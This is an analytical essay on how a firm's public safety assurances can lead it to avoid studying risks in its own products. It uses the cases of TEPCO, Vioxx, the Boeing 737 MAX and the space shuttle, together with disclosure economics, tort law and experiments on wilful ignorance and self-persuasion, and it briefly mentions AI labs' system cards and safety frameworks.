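# How Public Safety Assurances by Firms Feed Back into Their Internal Risk Priorities

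## What a public safety assurance is and how it can act on the firm that gives it

Telling the public that a product is safe can change what a firm afterwards wants to know about it. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station, where three reactors melted down after the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011. TEPCO later examined why it had stopped adding defences against severe accidents. Its *Reassessment of Fukushima Nuclear Accident and Outline of Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2012) gives as one reason that accepting the need for them would have made it "difficult to explain that the current nuclear power station was completely safe".

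A public safety assurance is a statement to customers, investors, regulators or the public that a product is safe or that its risks are under control. It may be a press release, a chief executive's testimony or a guide's remark on a plant tour. A finding is a result, estimate or report inside the firm that bears on how dangerous the product is, such as a trial result or an engineer's figure for a failure rate. Internal risk priorities are which of the product's risks the firm chooses to study, staff, fund, escalate and fix. A firm's budget is better evidence of these priorities than its mission statement. In its March 2013 reform plan, TEPCO wrote that all its former nuclear executives had considered safety the top priority. But those executives accepted repair costs of tens of billions of yen for cracks that could force a long shutdown, and did not make the battery rooms watertight.

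### Outcome, process and comparison

Assurances differ in what they promise, and so in what can contradict them. Some concern an outcome, and any evidence of serious harm counts against these, whoever produces it. Merck, for example, claimed a "favorable cardiovascular safety profile" for its arthritis painkiller Vioxx. In 2001 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) called that claim "simply incomprehensible", as the epidemiologist Bruce Psaty (2004) told a Senate committee. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes.

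After the first of two crashes of its 737 MAX airliner, Boeing gave the public a comparative assurance, saying the plane was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". After the second crash, it gave an assurance about process, saying there had been no slips or gaps in the plane's certification. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2022), charged Boeing and its former chief executive with misleading the public. A comparative assurance is hard to check because the firm may have little data on rival products, and it can be true of a dangerous product if rival products are dangerous too.

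Only evidence about the firm's own conduct can contradict a process assurance. If a firm has promised only to test before release, it breaks the promise by skipping a test, not by getting a bad result. In principle, a process assurance therefore gives the firm a reason to look for problems. But listeners and the people who repeat the assurance easily take it as a promise about the outcome. TEPCO's policy for talking to visitors began from the premise that nuclear power is dangerous and needs controls. TEPCO concluded that the public took this to mean that the company had taken safety measures and the plants were therefore safe on the whole, and a "myth of safety" grew out of this. Some employees later regretted having told visitors that the plants were absolutely safe.

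Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, also give assurances about their products. A lab usually publishes a system card with a new model, which reports the model's tests, abilities and risks. It also publishes a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them, so the framework is mostly a process assurance.

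### The loop

The effect begins when people act on the assurance. Doctors prescribe the drug, investors buy the shares, a town agrees to live beside the reactor, or a court or regulator accepts the firm's account of the risk. If a contrary finding then turns up, any firm would face redesign, warnings and lost sales, even if it had never given an assurance. A firm that gave one faces further losses because the finding contradicts what it said. Investors may sue over the earlier statement, and regulators may stop believing the firm's other statements.

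In practice, people inside a firm weigh the disruption of a safety measure together with the damage from admitting that it is needed. Slides that TEPCO (2012) presented to its outside monitoring committee in October 2012 list several fears that had discouraged further measures against severe accidents. Staff worried about litigation if the company was seen to admit that the measures were necessary, about alarm in the towns around the plants, and about having to shut reactors until the work was complete. A shutdown would hurt even an operator that had given no assurance, but admitting that the measures were necessary would mainly hurt one that had said they were not.

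So the firm adjusts what it looks for, without anyone having to order it. A manager who expects the answer to one question to be expensive can spend the year's budget on another, and in some economic models a firm does best by choosing not to test. This completes a feedback loop, because less investigation produces fewer contrary findings, the firm can repeat its assurance with a clearer conscience, and more people come to rely on it.

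The adjustment can occur at four points inside an organisation:

- Whether anyone studies the risk. Psaty told the senators that millions of Americans took Vioxx while its cardiovascular safety was in question, because nobody had run large long-term trials soon enough.
- How staff estimate it. The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, reported that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a space shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 and its managers put it at 1 in 100,000.
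- How staff classify it. A hazard's formal category decides how much testing and review it gets. In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe new flight-control software on the 737 MAX, called MCAS, as an addition to an older system. The final report of the House Transportation Committee quotes their reason: calling it new might bring "greater certification and training impact".
- Whether anyone acts. In 2008 TEPCO's own calculation gave a possible tsunami height of 15.7 metres at Fukushima. The company asked a civil engineering society to study the scenario and built no defence against such a wave.

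Each of these examples can also be explained without an assurance. They differ in how much evidence they leave. An investigator can find two conflicting estimates or a classification form in the files, but a study that nobody proposed leaves no record.

### What the effect is easily confused with

A firm caught in this feedback loop never obtains the finding that its product is dangerous, or obtains a milder one. This differs, at least in principle, from lying, where the firm hides a danger it already knows about. The two problems need different remedies, because a rule that forces a firm to disclose everything it knows does little about what it has avoided learning.

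Ordinary cost and schedule pressure is much harder to rule out as an explanation, as the Boeing plan shows. In the company's compliance database, staff objected to the MCAS name because "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost". In the passages that the House Transportation Committee quotes, they write about manuals and training but don't mention anything Boeing had told the public about safety. Boeing answered that it had never hidden MCAS from the FAA, the aviation regulator, and that its employees had repeatedly described the system as new. TEPCO's account also allows for this explanation. After a run of scandals and an earthquake in 2007, management pressed the nuclear departments to keep reactors running for more of the year, and that pressure alone could have lowered the priority of severe-accident work. The question in such cases is whether the firm would have behaved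 the same way if it had said nothing in public.

In a 1996 book on the loss of the shuttle Challenger, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described a gradual slide in standards that she called "normalization of deviance". Hot gas was damaging the rubber O-ring seals in the shuttle's boosters. Engineers made repairs, the shuttle kept returning, and NASA came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that Vaughan found an organisation that had made a mistake by following its own procedures, though she had expected to find calculating managers who broke the rules. Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* quotes a passage from her book in which engineers and managers together arrive at a view of the situation that lets them carry on "as if nothing was wrong".

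That slide depends on experience. A flight returns damaged but safe, and the standard loosens a little before the next one. This would happen even in an organisation that never spoke to the public. An assurance needs an audience to have its effect, but the effect can start before anyone has used the product. Normalization therefore loosens standards after each lucky escape, whereas an assurance should change a firm's behaviour from about the time people begin to rely on it. Both can occur in one organisation. Feynman described the slide at NASA, where the criteria used in flight reviews showed a "gradually decreasing strictness". He also thought that NASA's management exaggerated the shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy", and he left open whether it did so for internal or external consumption.

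Firms also make honest mistakes. A review commissioned by Merck's board, which cost the company about $21 million, concluded that management had "acted with integrity" over Vioxx, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue*. A report that a company has paid for deserves some skepticism, but even if this one is right that Merck's executives did not lie, it does not settle whether the company's public position affected what they found convincing. In a large trial called VIGOR, patients on Vioxx had heart attacks at five times the rate of patients on naproxen, an older painkiller. Either Vioxx was harmful, or naproxen protected the heart, or both, and Merck settled on the naproxen explanation. Psaty considered this highly unlikely because any protective effect of naproxen was far too small to account for the difference.

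One such judgement could be a simple mistake. Mistakes unrelated to a firm's interests should sometimes overstate the danger, so a long run of mistakes that understate it is suspicious. But the run doesn't show that the public assurance is the cause, because cost pressure would produce it too.

### What would count as evidence

The best evidence would be a document from the time in which someone cites the public assurance as the reason for not looking into a risk. TEPCO's remark about the difficulty of explaining comes close in content, but a task force under the company's president wrote it after the disaster. Two months before the remark, CBS News reported, the company had acknowledged for the first time that it could have avoided the crisis. The remark has the credibility of an admission, but it is still hindsight from a company that was presenting a plan for its own reform.

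In an older document from November 2010, four months before the tsunami, TEPCO's committee on nuclear risks considered a scenario about an accident more severe than its plants were designed to withstand. The scenario described new regulation, costly refitting of existing reactors and a revived lawsuit against a plant's permit. Nobody drew up a scenario in which the accident happened. TEPCO later said it had understood severe accidents as a regulatory risk. This is good evidence of what worried managers, but much weaker evidence that a public claim caused the worry, because the scenario as quoted doesn't mention one.

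Documents may also record a different reason, which someone then has to judge. In April 2000 Edward Scolnick, Merck's head of research, proposed a study that would compare 10,000 patients on Vioxx with the same number on Tylenol. He wrote to a colleague that the company could not be certain what was happening until it ran the study. Insurance Journal's *Merck Scientist Testifies on Concerns About Vioxx Safety, Pressure from FDA* (2005) reports his later testimony that his development team had said the study could not be done, because taking Tylenol for that long would be unsafe for arthritis patients; the drug can damage the kidneys. The objection is reasonable on its face, but an investigator would want to know whether the team then suggested another comparison drug.

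The order of events is a cruder test, but it rules out some explanations. Boeing's statements after the crashes cannot have influenced how its employees described MCAS in 2013, five years before the first crash. If an assurance mattered there, it was an earlier one. At Merck, Scolnick sent an internal email about the VIGOR results a month before the company issued a news release confirming a "favorable cardiovascular safety profile", according to California Healthline's *Internal E-mails Indicate Merck Was Aware of Vioxx Risks*. The release therefore cannot explain what was in the email, and could have affected only what Merck chose to study from then on.

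The most persuasive evidence would come from comparing firms that gave assurances with similar firms, selling similar products, that did not. Accident inquiries seldom provide this comparison, because they usually examine one organisation. Differences between regulators could account for the contrasts in the rough comparisons that exist. American and European reactor operators went on adding severe-accident measures after 2002, when TEPCO stopped, but the US regulator had ordered some of the American measures. Makers of statins, a type of cholesterol drug, ran the kind of long, large trials that Vioxx lacked, but according to Psaty, the FDA had insisted on them.

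### Why disasters are a biased sample

Most of what is known about what happens inside these organisations comes from inquiries held after disasters. If a firm reassures the public, skips a study and its product turns out to be harmless, no inquiry examines its internal emails.

Inquiries held only after disasters can make public assurances seem to affect safety work when they don't. Suppose 1,000 firms have one product each, and 900 assure the public that their product is safe while 100 say nothing. Suppose also that 30 per cent of each group skip an important safety study, so the assurances make no difference. That leaves 300 unstudied products. If one in thirty of these causes a disaster, there will be ten inquiries. All ten will find a missing study, and nine will also find a public assurance. Together, their reports would look like overwhelming evidence that assurances lead firms to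 skip studies, even though the assurances had no effect in this example. Measuring the effect requires knowing how often each group skipped the study, which means also examining the files of the 990 firms that had no disaster.

The bias can also hide cases in which a public promise made a firm look harder for faults and repair one in time, because without an accident there is no report. Firms that ignored faults but by luck had no accident are missing from the record too, so promises could lead firms to ignore faults more often than the disasters suggest.

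To guard against this, Feynman also examined the history of the shuttle's three main engines, which had worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight. He wanted to find out whether the weaknesses behind the accident were confined to the boosters. The rules for certifying the engines had deteriorated in much the same way. When turbine blades cracked, for instance, officials proposed to count only a complete fracture as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. His check shows that standards had also slipped in a part that did not cause the accident. But the engines and the boosters belonged to one programme under the same NASA management, and he could not compare it with a space agency that had promised less.

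## Why a firm may choose not to test its product

Unlike an accident inquiry, an economic model can compare two firms that differ only in what they told the public, because the modeler can hold everything else fixed. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) is a good starting point, although its model includes no public assurances. It examines when a firm will pay to learn how dangerous its product is, and whether a legal duty to disclose what it learns makes it less willing to find out.

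### A model of testing and disclosure

Each firm in the model sells a different product, and at first no firm knows how much harm its own product will cause. Firms and buyers know how harm varies across products. A firm can pay for a test that reveals the harm from its own product, and the cost differs from firm to firm. Buyers cannot see whether a firm has tested, so if a firm is silent about risk, they have to guess why. They buy only if the product is worth more to them than its price plus the harm they expect from it.

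Suppose the law obliges firms to disclose whatever they learn. Silence can then only mean that a firm did not test, so buyers expect average harm from its product. A firm that does test earns more after a good result and less after a bad one, and the two partly cancel out. What remains is the value of the test to the firm:

E[π(h)] − π(E[h])

Here h is the harm, π(h) is the firm's profit when buyers know that harm, and E means the average over all possible results. Polinsky and Shavell prove that the difference is positive, because a firm that knows h can set a better price. A firm tests if the test costs less than this difference. The difference is usually less than the information is worth to society, because buyers keep part of the benefit. When demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, it is exactly half.

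If firms may keep test results to themselves, they can publish the good ones and withhold the bad ones. In a 1981 model by the economist Sanford Grossman, buyers' suspicion of silent firms prevents this. Every firm in his model knows its own quality, and the best of the silent firms always gains by disclosing it. Once that firm has disclosed, the next best gains by doing the same, and so on until a low-quality firm can no longer pass for a better one. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, some silent firms do not know how risky their product is. Buyers mark down every silent firm, but by less than a dangerous product deserves, so a firm with a bad result benefits from being indistinguishable from those that don't know their risk.

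If s is the harm that buyers expect from a silent firm, the value of a test is now the average of

π(h) − π(s) when h is below s, and 0 otherwise.

A test is worth more to a firm that may withhold the result than to one that must disclose it. The firm can avoid part of the loss from a bad result by withholding it, and it is worse off if it doesn't test, because buyers may suspect it of hiding a bad result. More firms therefore test when disclosure is voluntary. Polinsky and Shavell show that either rule can be better for the public, since mandatory disclosure gives buyers every result from fewer tests, while voluntary disclosure gives them only the good results from more tests.

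Regulators seldom know enough to resolve the dilemma by ordering exactly the right amount of testing and then demanding the results. Polinsky and Shavell cite US rules that required bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and mattress makers to test for fire resistance but not for toxic smoke.

In a 2006 working paper, Polinsky and Shavell explained how their model differed from earlier ones. In *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1984) assumed that information was free, so firms in their model always acquire and disclose it. Farrell (1986) assumed that it was costly and found that firms might learn less if they had to disclose what they learned. In Shavell's 1994 model, compulsory disclosure is always better than voluntary disclosure, because sellers capture the whole benefit of the information and so test the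 right amount.

In the model so far, firms have not paid for the harm they cause. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took too little care in making the product. Courts set the standard of care correctly, and firms meet it because doing so is cheaper than paying damages. Firms are therefore never liable, buyers bear the harm themselves, and all the earlier results still hold.

Under strict liability, the firm pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. Buyers who expect full compensation stop caring about the risk, so a duty to disclose makes no difference to them or to the firm. The firm still has a reason to test, because harm is one of its production costs and it needs to know its costs to set a price. But if victims can't collect compensation, for example because they can't prove what hurt them, the firm doesn't bear the full cost and buyers have reason to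 worry again.

### Adding an assurance: a worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A product is low-risk with probability 0.8. Buyers pay 110 for a product shown to be low-risk and 60 for one shown to be high-risk. If they know that no firm hides a bad result, they pay the average for an untested product: 0.8 × 110 + 0.2 × 60 = 100. A test costs 3 and is always right. Half the firms cannot test, and buyers don't know which half.

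If firms must disclose bad results, a firm that tests earns 100 on average, minus 3 for the test. This leaves 97, less than the 100 it would earn without testing, so no firm tests.

Suppose that firms may withhold bad results and that every firm able to test does so. Out of 100 firms, 50 cannot test, and their products are worth 100 on average. Another 40 publish good results, and their products are worth 110. The remaining 10 withhold bad results, and their products are worth 60. Buyers cannot tell these 10 firms from the 50 that cannot test, so they will pay (50 × 100 + 10 × 60) / 60 = 93.3 for a product from any of the 60. After the test's cost of 3, a firm that tests can expect 0.8 × 110 + 0.2 × 93.3 − 3 = 103.7, compared with 93.3 if it does not test, so every firm that can test will do so. Even the first firm to test would gain, because it could expect 105 from testing when buyers were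 still paying 100 for untested products.

Now suppose that the second rule still applies, but the firms have already called their products safe. The cost of contradiction, X, is what a firm loses because a finding conflicts with its own assurance, beyond what the finding would have cost anyway. Assume the firm bears X on any bad result, published or not. For a result the firm keeps secret, X is an expected loss. For example, if the result has a one-in-four chance of leaking and a leak would cost 240, X is 60. Since one test in five turns out badly, X lowers the return to testing by 0.2X.

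| Cost of contradiction (X) | Gain from testing if no other firm tests | Gain from testing if every firm that can test does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 10.3 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 6.3 |
| 40 | −3.0 | 2.3 |
| 60 | −7.0 | −1.7 |

When X is below 25, a firm gains from testing whatever other firms do, and when X is above about 52, it never does. Between those values, a firm should test only if the others do, because each firm that publishes a good result makes those that publish nothing look worse. Firms in one industry could therefore all test while those in another do not, even if the two industries have identical products and costs.

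A firm facing an X of 60 sells an untested product and keeps calling it safe. This is strategic ignorance, choosing not to get information because having it would be costly.

A regulator or court could also penalize firms for selling untested products. With X at 60 and nobody testing, a test yields 93 and no test yields 100, so an expected penalty above 7 would make testing pay again. If firms also had to disclose bad results, the expected penalty would have to exceed 15, about twice as much, because a product with a bad result would then sell for 60 instead of 100.

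The biggest omission is that a firm can use a finding to fix the product. Suppose that a repair costs 5 and turns a high-risk product into one that buyers accept as low-risk. Testing then yields 0.8 × 110 + 0.2 × 105 − 3 = 106 under either disclosure rule, so firms that can test do so even if they must publish the results. An X above 30 would still stop them from testing. A firm that fixes a fault before making any safety claim has no earlier statement to contradict, but once it has sold the product as safe, the repair may look like an admission that it wasn't, as TEPCO's staff feared about new defences at its reactors.

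The example also fixes the number of units sold, so the firm gains nothing from a test whose results it must publish. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, such a test has some value, and firms with cheap tests run them. A real test can also give false alarms, which would trigger X for a product that was fine.

Firms in the example also cannot choose what kind of test to run. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) models sellers who can, and concludes that simple pass/fail tests would probably dominate the market. A firm worried about X might go further and pick a test its product is almost sure to pass.

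Finally, nobody in the example ever finds out that an untested product was dangerous. If a dangerous product visibly harmed customers within months, the contradiction would become known whether or not the firm had tested, and the firm would gain much less by skipping the test.

### What courts make of a firm's knowledge

A firm may avoid testing its product partly because some legal rules make its liability depend on what it knew. In US law, some kinds of fraud require scienter, meaning that whoever made a false statement knew at the time that it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. A firm that honestly calls its product safe and turns out to be wrong has not committed this kind of fraud, though a claim with no basis may count as reckless. After a bad test result, the firm can't repeat the claim without risking liability, and if it stops making the claim, investors and customers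 may notice.

Knowing about a danger can also make an ordinary injury case more expensive for a firm to lose. A US jury may award punitive damages on top of compensation, but the plaintiff usually has to show something worse than carelessness, such as conscious disregard of a known danger. An internal report describing the danger would greatly help the plaintiff show this.

Under other rules, a firm can be liable for dangers it didn't know about. In many negligence and failure-to-warn cases, liability depends on whether the firm "knew or should have known" of the danger. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American injury law, a seller must also warn of dangers it should have discovered by "reasonable, developed human skill and foresight".

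The law professor Wendy Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argued that manufacturers of toxic products can gain a lot in practice by not testing them, even if they gain little on paper. Someone who develops cancer decades after exposure to a chemical has to prove that the chemical more likely than not caused the illness. That takes scientific research, and if the manufacturer hasn't done any, there may be none. The government's own testing programme needed six to eight years for each chemical. Wagner accepts that science cannot settle some of these questions, since researchers can't ethically dose people with suspected poisons. But others stay open only because nobody paid for a study. Courts make the victim bear both kinds of uncertainty, which gives manufacturers what she calls "immunity for ignorance".

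Testing does not reliably protect a manufacturer from liability. Some courts excuse a firm whose research was "state of the art" when it sold the product, but others do not, and the plaintiff usually chooses the court. New Jersey's supreme court allowed the defence in a drug case and refused it in an asbestos case within a few years of each other. If a jury decides that a testing programme fell slightly short of the standard, the firm loses the defence, and the plaintiff can use any bad results against it.

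Wagner reported that no toxicity research was available for more than 80 per cent of chemicals in commerce. She also cited a 1984 survey by the National Research Council, a US scientific advisory body, which found that the amount of testing on a chemical was unrelated to how much concern the Council's experts thought it warranted. The tests that firms had run were typically the cheapest and quickest. These findings show that manufacturers tested little, but they are much weaker evidence of why. Firms that only wanted to save money would have left the same gaps. If fear of bad news were the main motive, one might expect the most suspicious chemicals to have been tested least, which the Council did not find.

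In 1981 the chief executive of Monsanto, a chemical company, said that it took the lead in testing and that regulators had "no relevance at all" to its need for testing programmes. But in the early 1990s Monsanto objected when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required screening tests on several chemicals, at an estimated $200,000 to $328,000 each. Wagner inferred, but did not know, that Monsanto might not have been running even these basic tests voluntarily. An outsider who relied on the chief executive's statement could not have checked it.

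The argument applies to harms that develop slowly and could have many causes. Wagner excludes injuries that appear right after exposure and rare diseases linked to one substance, because victims can trace these more easily. The argument would therefore have little relevance to an airliner, since a crash at least makes clear that something failed.

Wagner (2004) similarly complained that the law often does not require firms to assess the harm they may cause, and regulates them more if they do assess it. In *When a Corporation’s Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, Wagner (2024) described corporations that were still postponing liability by controlling the research on their products.

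A manufacturer that has never mentioned safety has the same reason to leave a chemical untested, but a public assurance adds to that reason.

### Experiments on avoided information

People also avoid information when only their conscience is at stake. In 2007 Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang published an experiment that others have since repeated many times. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) describes the design. A participant chooses between option A, which pays the participant $6, and option B, which pays $5. In one version, a second person receives $1 if the participant picks A and $5 if the participant picks B, so being fair costs the participant a dollar. In another version, the second person's payments are swapped, so A is better for both. The participant doesn't know which version is in play but can find out by clicking a button.

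Forty-four per cent of participants chose without finding out whether giving up a dollar would help the other person. This was surprising because many people in a separate group, who knew it would help, had been willing to give up the dollar. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the result in a double-blind version, which makes it unlikely that participants were just performing for the experimenters.

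A meta-analysis by Vu and colleagues, *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in variations of this experiment. Forty per cent of participants avoided information they could easily have had. Altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points lower when participants could avoid the information than when they were given it. Rates of ignorance varied widely between studies, from 16 to 73 per cent in the 14 published articles using the Dana game that Grossman and Hua examined. Some other studies, including ones with Norwegian participants and with donations, found no effect.

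Some of this ignorance may be inattention, as Grossman and Hua acknowledge. But participants readily looked when ignorance no longer gave them an excuse to take the larger payment, which suggests that many had been avoiding the answer on purpose. The default also had a large effect. In a 2014 experiment by Grossman, participants stayed ignorant most often when they had to act to learn the payoffs, less often when they had to choose whether to learn them, and least often when they would learn them unless they declined.

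In most firms, a safety study happens only if someone proposes it and finds the money, so the firm stays ignorant by default. The finding about defaults may therefore apply to firms, though a laboratory choice over a dollar is very different from a decision about a research budget. The experiments support the general claim that people avoid unwelcome knowledge, but they cannot show how much an assurance adds to this tendency, because the participants had made no public promise.

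### Whether "should have known" is enough

Economic theory supports, up to a point, the objection that a firm should gain nothing by skipping a test if courts hold it responsible for what it should have known. Wagner cites Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) for the case in which courts judge a firm's conduct only by the information it actually has. Information can then have negative value to the firm, which may refuse a test however cheap it is. Judging the firm by what it should have known removes the advantage of not testing.

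Courts have sometimes held that manufacturers must test their products. In *Borel v. Fibreboard*, a 1973 asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to an expert's standard of knowledge and said that a manufacturer "has a duty to test and inspect his product".

Whether such a duty changes a firm's behaviour depends on the expected penalty, which had to exceed 7 in the worked example with X at 60. If losing a lawsuit over an untested product would cost 70, the duty would change the firm's decision only if the firm expected more than a one-in-ten chance of losing. The "should have known" standard addresses only whether the firm was at fault. The victim must also prove that the product caused the injury, and may need the very study that the firm did not run. Wagner notes that a manufacturer can therefore violate the duty to test and still escape liability. The objection thus largely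 fails for slow, ambiguous harms, but it is much stronger where the injury is quick and its cause is plain.

Even when the cause is clear, people may blame an ignorant actor less than a knowing one. Bartling, Engl and Weber tested this in *Does Willful Ignorance Deflect Punishment?* (2013), using a game like Dana's with a third person who could punish the decision-maker. Punishers were easier on those who had stayed ignorant than on those who had knowingly made the same choice when the outcome was unfair, but harder on the ignorant when it was not. Injury suits usually follow bad outcomes, where a firm would benefit from this leniency. Judges and juries follow instructions that laboratory punishers do not have, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

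Under the criminal law doctrine of wilful ignorance, courts may treat a deliberate effort to stay ignorant as if it were knowledge. Alexander Sarch explains in *Criminally Ignorant* (2019) that if ignorance always excused people, they would have a clear incentive to stay ignorant while committing crimes. The doctrine is easier to apply to a manager who suspects a problem and tells staff not to look than to a firm that just never budgeted for a study.

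Regulators can also demand tests before a product goes on sale, as they do for drugs. Schachtman Law's *The Knowledge Remedy Proposal* criticises a legal scholar, Lahav, for extending complaints about inadequate testing to medicines, which must meet extensive safety requirements before and after approval. The criticism is fair, but required tests cover only what the regulator thought to ask about. Vioxx reached the market through this system without the large long-term trials that Psaty thought it needed.

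In *Deciphering the Chemical Soup*, Albert Lin proposed that courts treat the failure to test a chemical as a public nuisance, whether or not anyone can show that the chemical made them ill. This proposal is the closest to the penalty in the worked example, which a firm pays for selling an untested product even if the product turns out to be harmless. Courts would still have to decide how much testing is enough. Schachtman Law's point that a single epidemiological study rarely demonstrates causation suggests that one study would often not be enough.

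## How people who argue for safety come to believe it

Many people who give safety assurances sincerely believe the product is safe, so they see another study as a waste of money. They differ from a manager who skips a test because the result might be expensive, and who knows at some level what he is avoiding. Giving the assurance may have helped produce their belief, because people who have to persuade others often persuade themselves too, which economists call self-persuasion. This makes the feedback loop harder to break, since a penalty for hiding a danger does not deter someone who believes there is none.

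### Experiments on persuading others

In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) gave 288 people an intelligence test and put them in groups of four. Half of them then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing other participants, in short face-to-face interviews, that they had done well. Before the interviews, everyone estimated their chance of being in the top two of their group. Nobody else would see these estimates, and honest ones gave the best chance of a prize, so participants had no reason to bluff.

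The true average chance of being in the top two of four people is 50 per cent. Participants who knew nothing about the interviews estimated 57.8 per cent on average, and those who expected to persuade someone estimated 62.0 per cent. This difference stops being statistically significant if one very pessimistic participant is left out, but in a second experiment with 400 people it was larger, at 6.4 percentage points.

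The extra confidence also made people more convincing. Before the interviews, participants received feedback that was right three times in four, so some of them gained or lost confidence by chance. Each percentage point of confidence gained this way raised the interviewers' ratings by about a third of a point. A firm that promotes its most convincing spokespeople could therefore unintentionally favor spokespeople who believe its safety claims.

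Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) also found that people overestimated their performance when they expected to have to persuade others. When they could look for feedback on their performance, they searched in a way that made good news more likely. A safety assurance might similarly affect which studies a firm runs, even if nobody there has thought about the consequences of a bad result.

People may be vainer about their intelligence than about a product's safety, though. In *Self-Persuasion* (2021), Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele studied debaters' beliefs about the outside world at four international competitions. The 473 debaters argued 19 motions, on subjects such as geoengineering and breaking up technology companies. Organisers assigned them to sides at random and gave them 15 minutes to prepare. Just before speaking, the debaters estimated how likely certain factual statements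 were to be true, such as a claim about British opinion in a 2018 survey. They also estimated how likely their side was to win most of the debates in other rooms, where their own skill could not affect the result.

Before debaters knew their sides, the two groups held the same factual beliefs. After preparing, they were 7.2 percentage points apart on the facts and 5.9 points apart on the other debates, each group favouring the side it had to argue. Both gaps are about a quarter of a standard deviation. Debaters also divided money between charities, and their side had no clear effect on this before the debate. Averaged over the three measures, the effect was about a fifth of what comparable laboratory studies had found, which is a good reason to discount laboratory results when applying them to firms.

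The bias was hard to remove. An hour of debate did not close the gap between the two sides, although debaters could list more arguments for the other side afterwards. Raising the prize for an accurate answer from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. More experienced debaters showed less than half as much bias about the facts as the others, but just as much about their side's chances of winning. Experienced judges predicted the bias fairly well, so it persists even in a community that knows about it.

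One cause was that debaters came up with almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and didn't allow for this imbalance when they judged the case. The imbalance accounted for 14 per cent of the effect on factual beliefs and 44 per cent of the effect on confidence. Employees who spend a week collecting reasons to call a product safe could make the same mistake.

A shift of seven points could matter in a borderline case, such as whether an ambiguous trial result justifies another trial, but it would not convince anyone that a visibly lethal product was safe. The debaters' average estimates were also between 50 and 60 per cent, and we can learn little from a shift in that range about how an engineer would judge whether a part fails once in 1,000 uses or once in 100,000.

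### Dissonance and commitment

An older explanation for such changes of mind is cognitive dissonance, a theory that the psychologist Leon Festinger published in 1957. It holds that people feel discomfort when their actions conflict with their beliefs, and may change the beliefs to relieve it. In a 1959 experiment by Festinger and James Carlsmith, participants were paid to tell someone else that a boring task was enjoyable. Those who received $1 later rated the task as more interesting than those who received $20 did, supposedly because $20 was enough to excuse the lie. Later experimenters varied how free people were to refuse, instead of how much they were paid. By this theory, a spokesperson who volunteered to defend a product should come to believe in it more than one who was following orders.

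*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested the prediction with 4,898 participants recruited by 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Two groups of students wrote arguments for a policy they disliked, usually higher tuition fees. The experimenters reminded one group that they were free to refuse, and simply told the other to begin. A third group wrote about something else.

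The reminder made no difference to the students' attitudes. Writing arguments for the policy made students more favourable to it, by about a quarter of a standard deviation compared with the third group, who wrote about something else. The students who argued for the policy still disliked it, giving it an average rating of about 2.6 on a nine-point scale, compared with 2.1 in the third group.

Earlier support for the theory came from very small experiments. The 1983 study that Vaidis and colleagues adapted had ten people in each group. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) reviewed about a hundred earlier studies of this kind and found a median of 13.5 people per group. Reliably detecting an effect of typical size takes about 86 per group.

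Critics objected that the students who received plain instructions still felt fairly free to refuse, so the two groups may have been too alike. Sleegers and colleagues replied that such students had felt even freer in some earlier studies, which researchers still interpreted as support for dissonance theory. They do not claim to have disproved the theory, since they repeated only one of its standard experiments. The replication also cannot settle why writing the arguments had an effect. Vaidis and colleagues consider both dissonance and simple self-persuasion possible.

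The results suggest that an engineer who drafts a defence of the product on her manager's orders may be as affected as the executive who decided to defend it, if arguing a case changes people's minds whether or not they chose to argue it. Colleagues who never have to make the case would be less affected.

A related idea, escalation of commitment, is that people put more into a failing decision when they made it themselves. In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw asked business students to invest a company's research money. After poor results, students who had chosen the first investment themselves put more money into the failing division than students who had taken over someone else's choice. An executive who has personally vouched for a product might react to bad news in the same way, though Staw's students had not assured the public of anything.

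### How denial spreads in a group

*Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) models why, even in a firm with many employees, people might not notice when their colleagues are fooling themselves. In the model, members of a group work on a joint project and all receive the same news about it. The news is good with probability q, in which case the project's value is θH. Otherwise the news is bad and the value is θL. Each member either carries on, at some cost, or stops. A share α of a member's result depends on the member's own choice, and 1 − α on what the others do.

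Members also look forward to gains and dread losses, so bad news hurts before any loss occurs. A member can face the news and stop, or put it out of mind and carry on hopefully. If the project's value after bad news, θL, is still positive, colleagues who carry on improve everyone's prospects, which makes the news easier to face. If θL is negative, colleagues who carry on add to everyone's losses. Each member then has more to dread and is more tempted to ignore the news, so denial spreads from one member to another.

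Facing the news and denying it can both be stable in the same group if

(1 − q)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL)

The left side is the probability of bad news multiplied by the difference between the project's good and bad values. The right side is the loss each member suffers when all the others carry on after bad news. The condition is easiest to meet when bad news is rare and members' fates are closely tied. Members must also care moderately about hope and dread, because they all face the news if they care too little and all deny it if they care too much.

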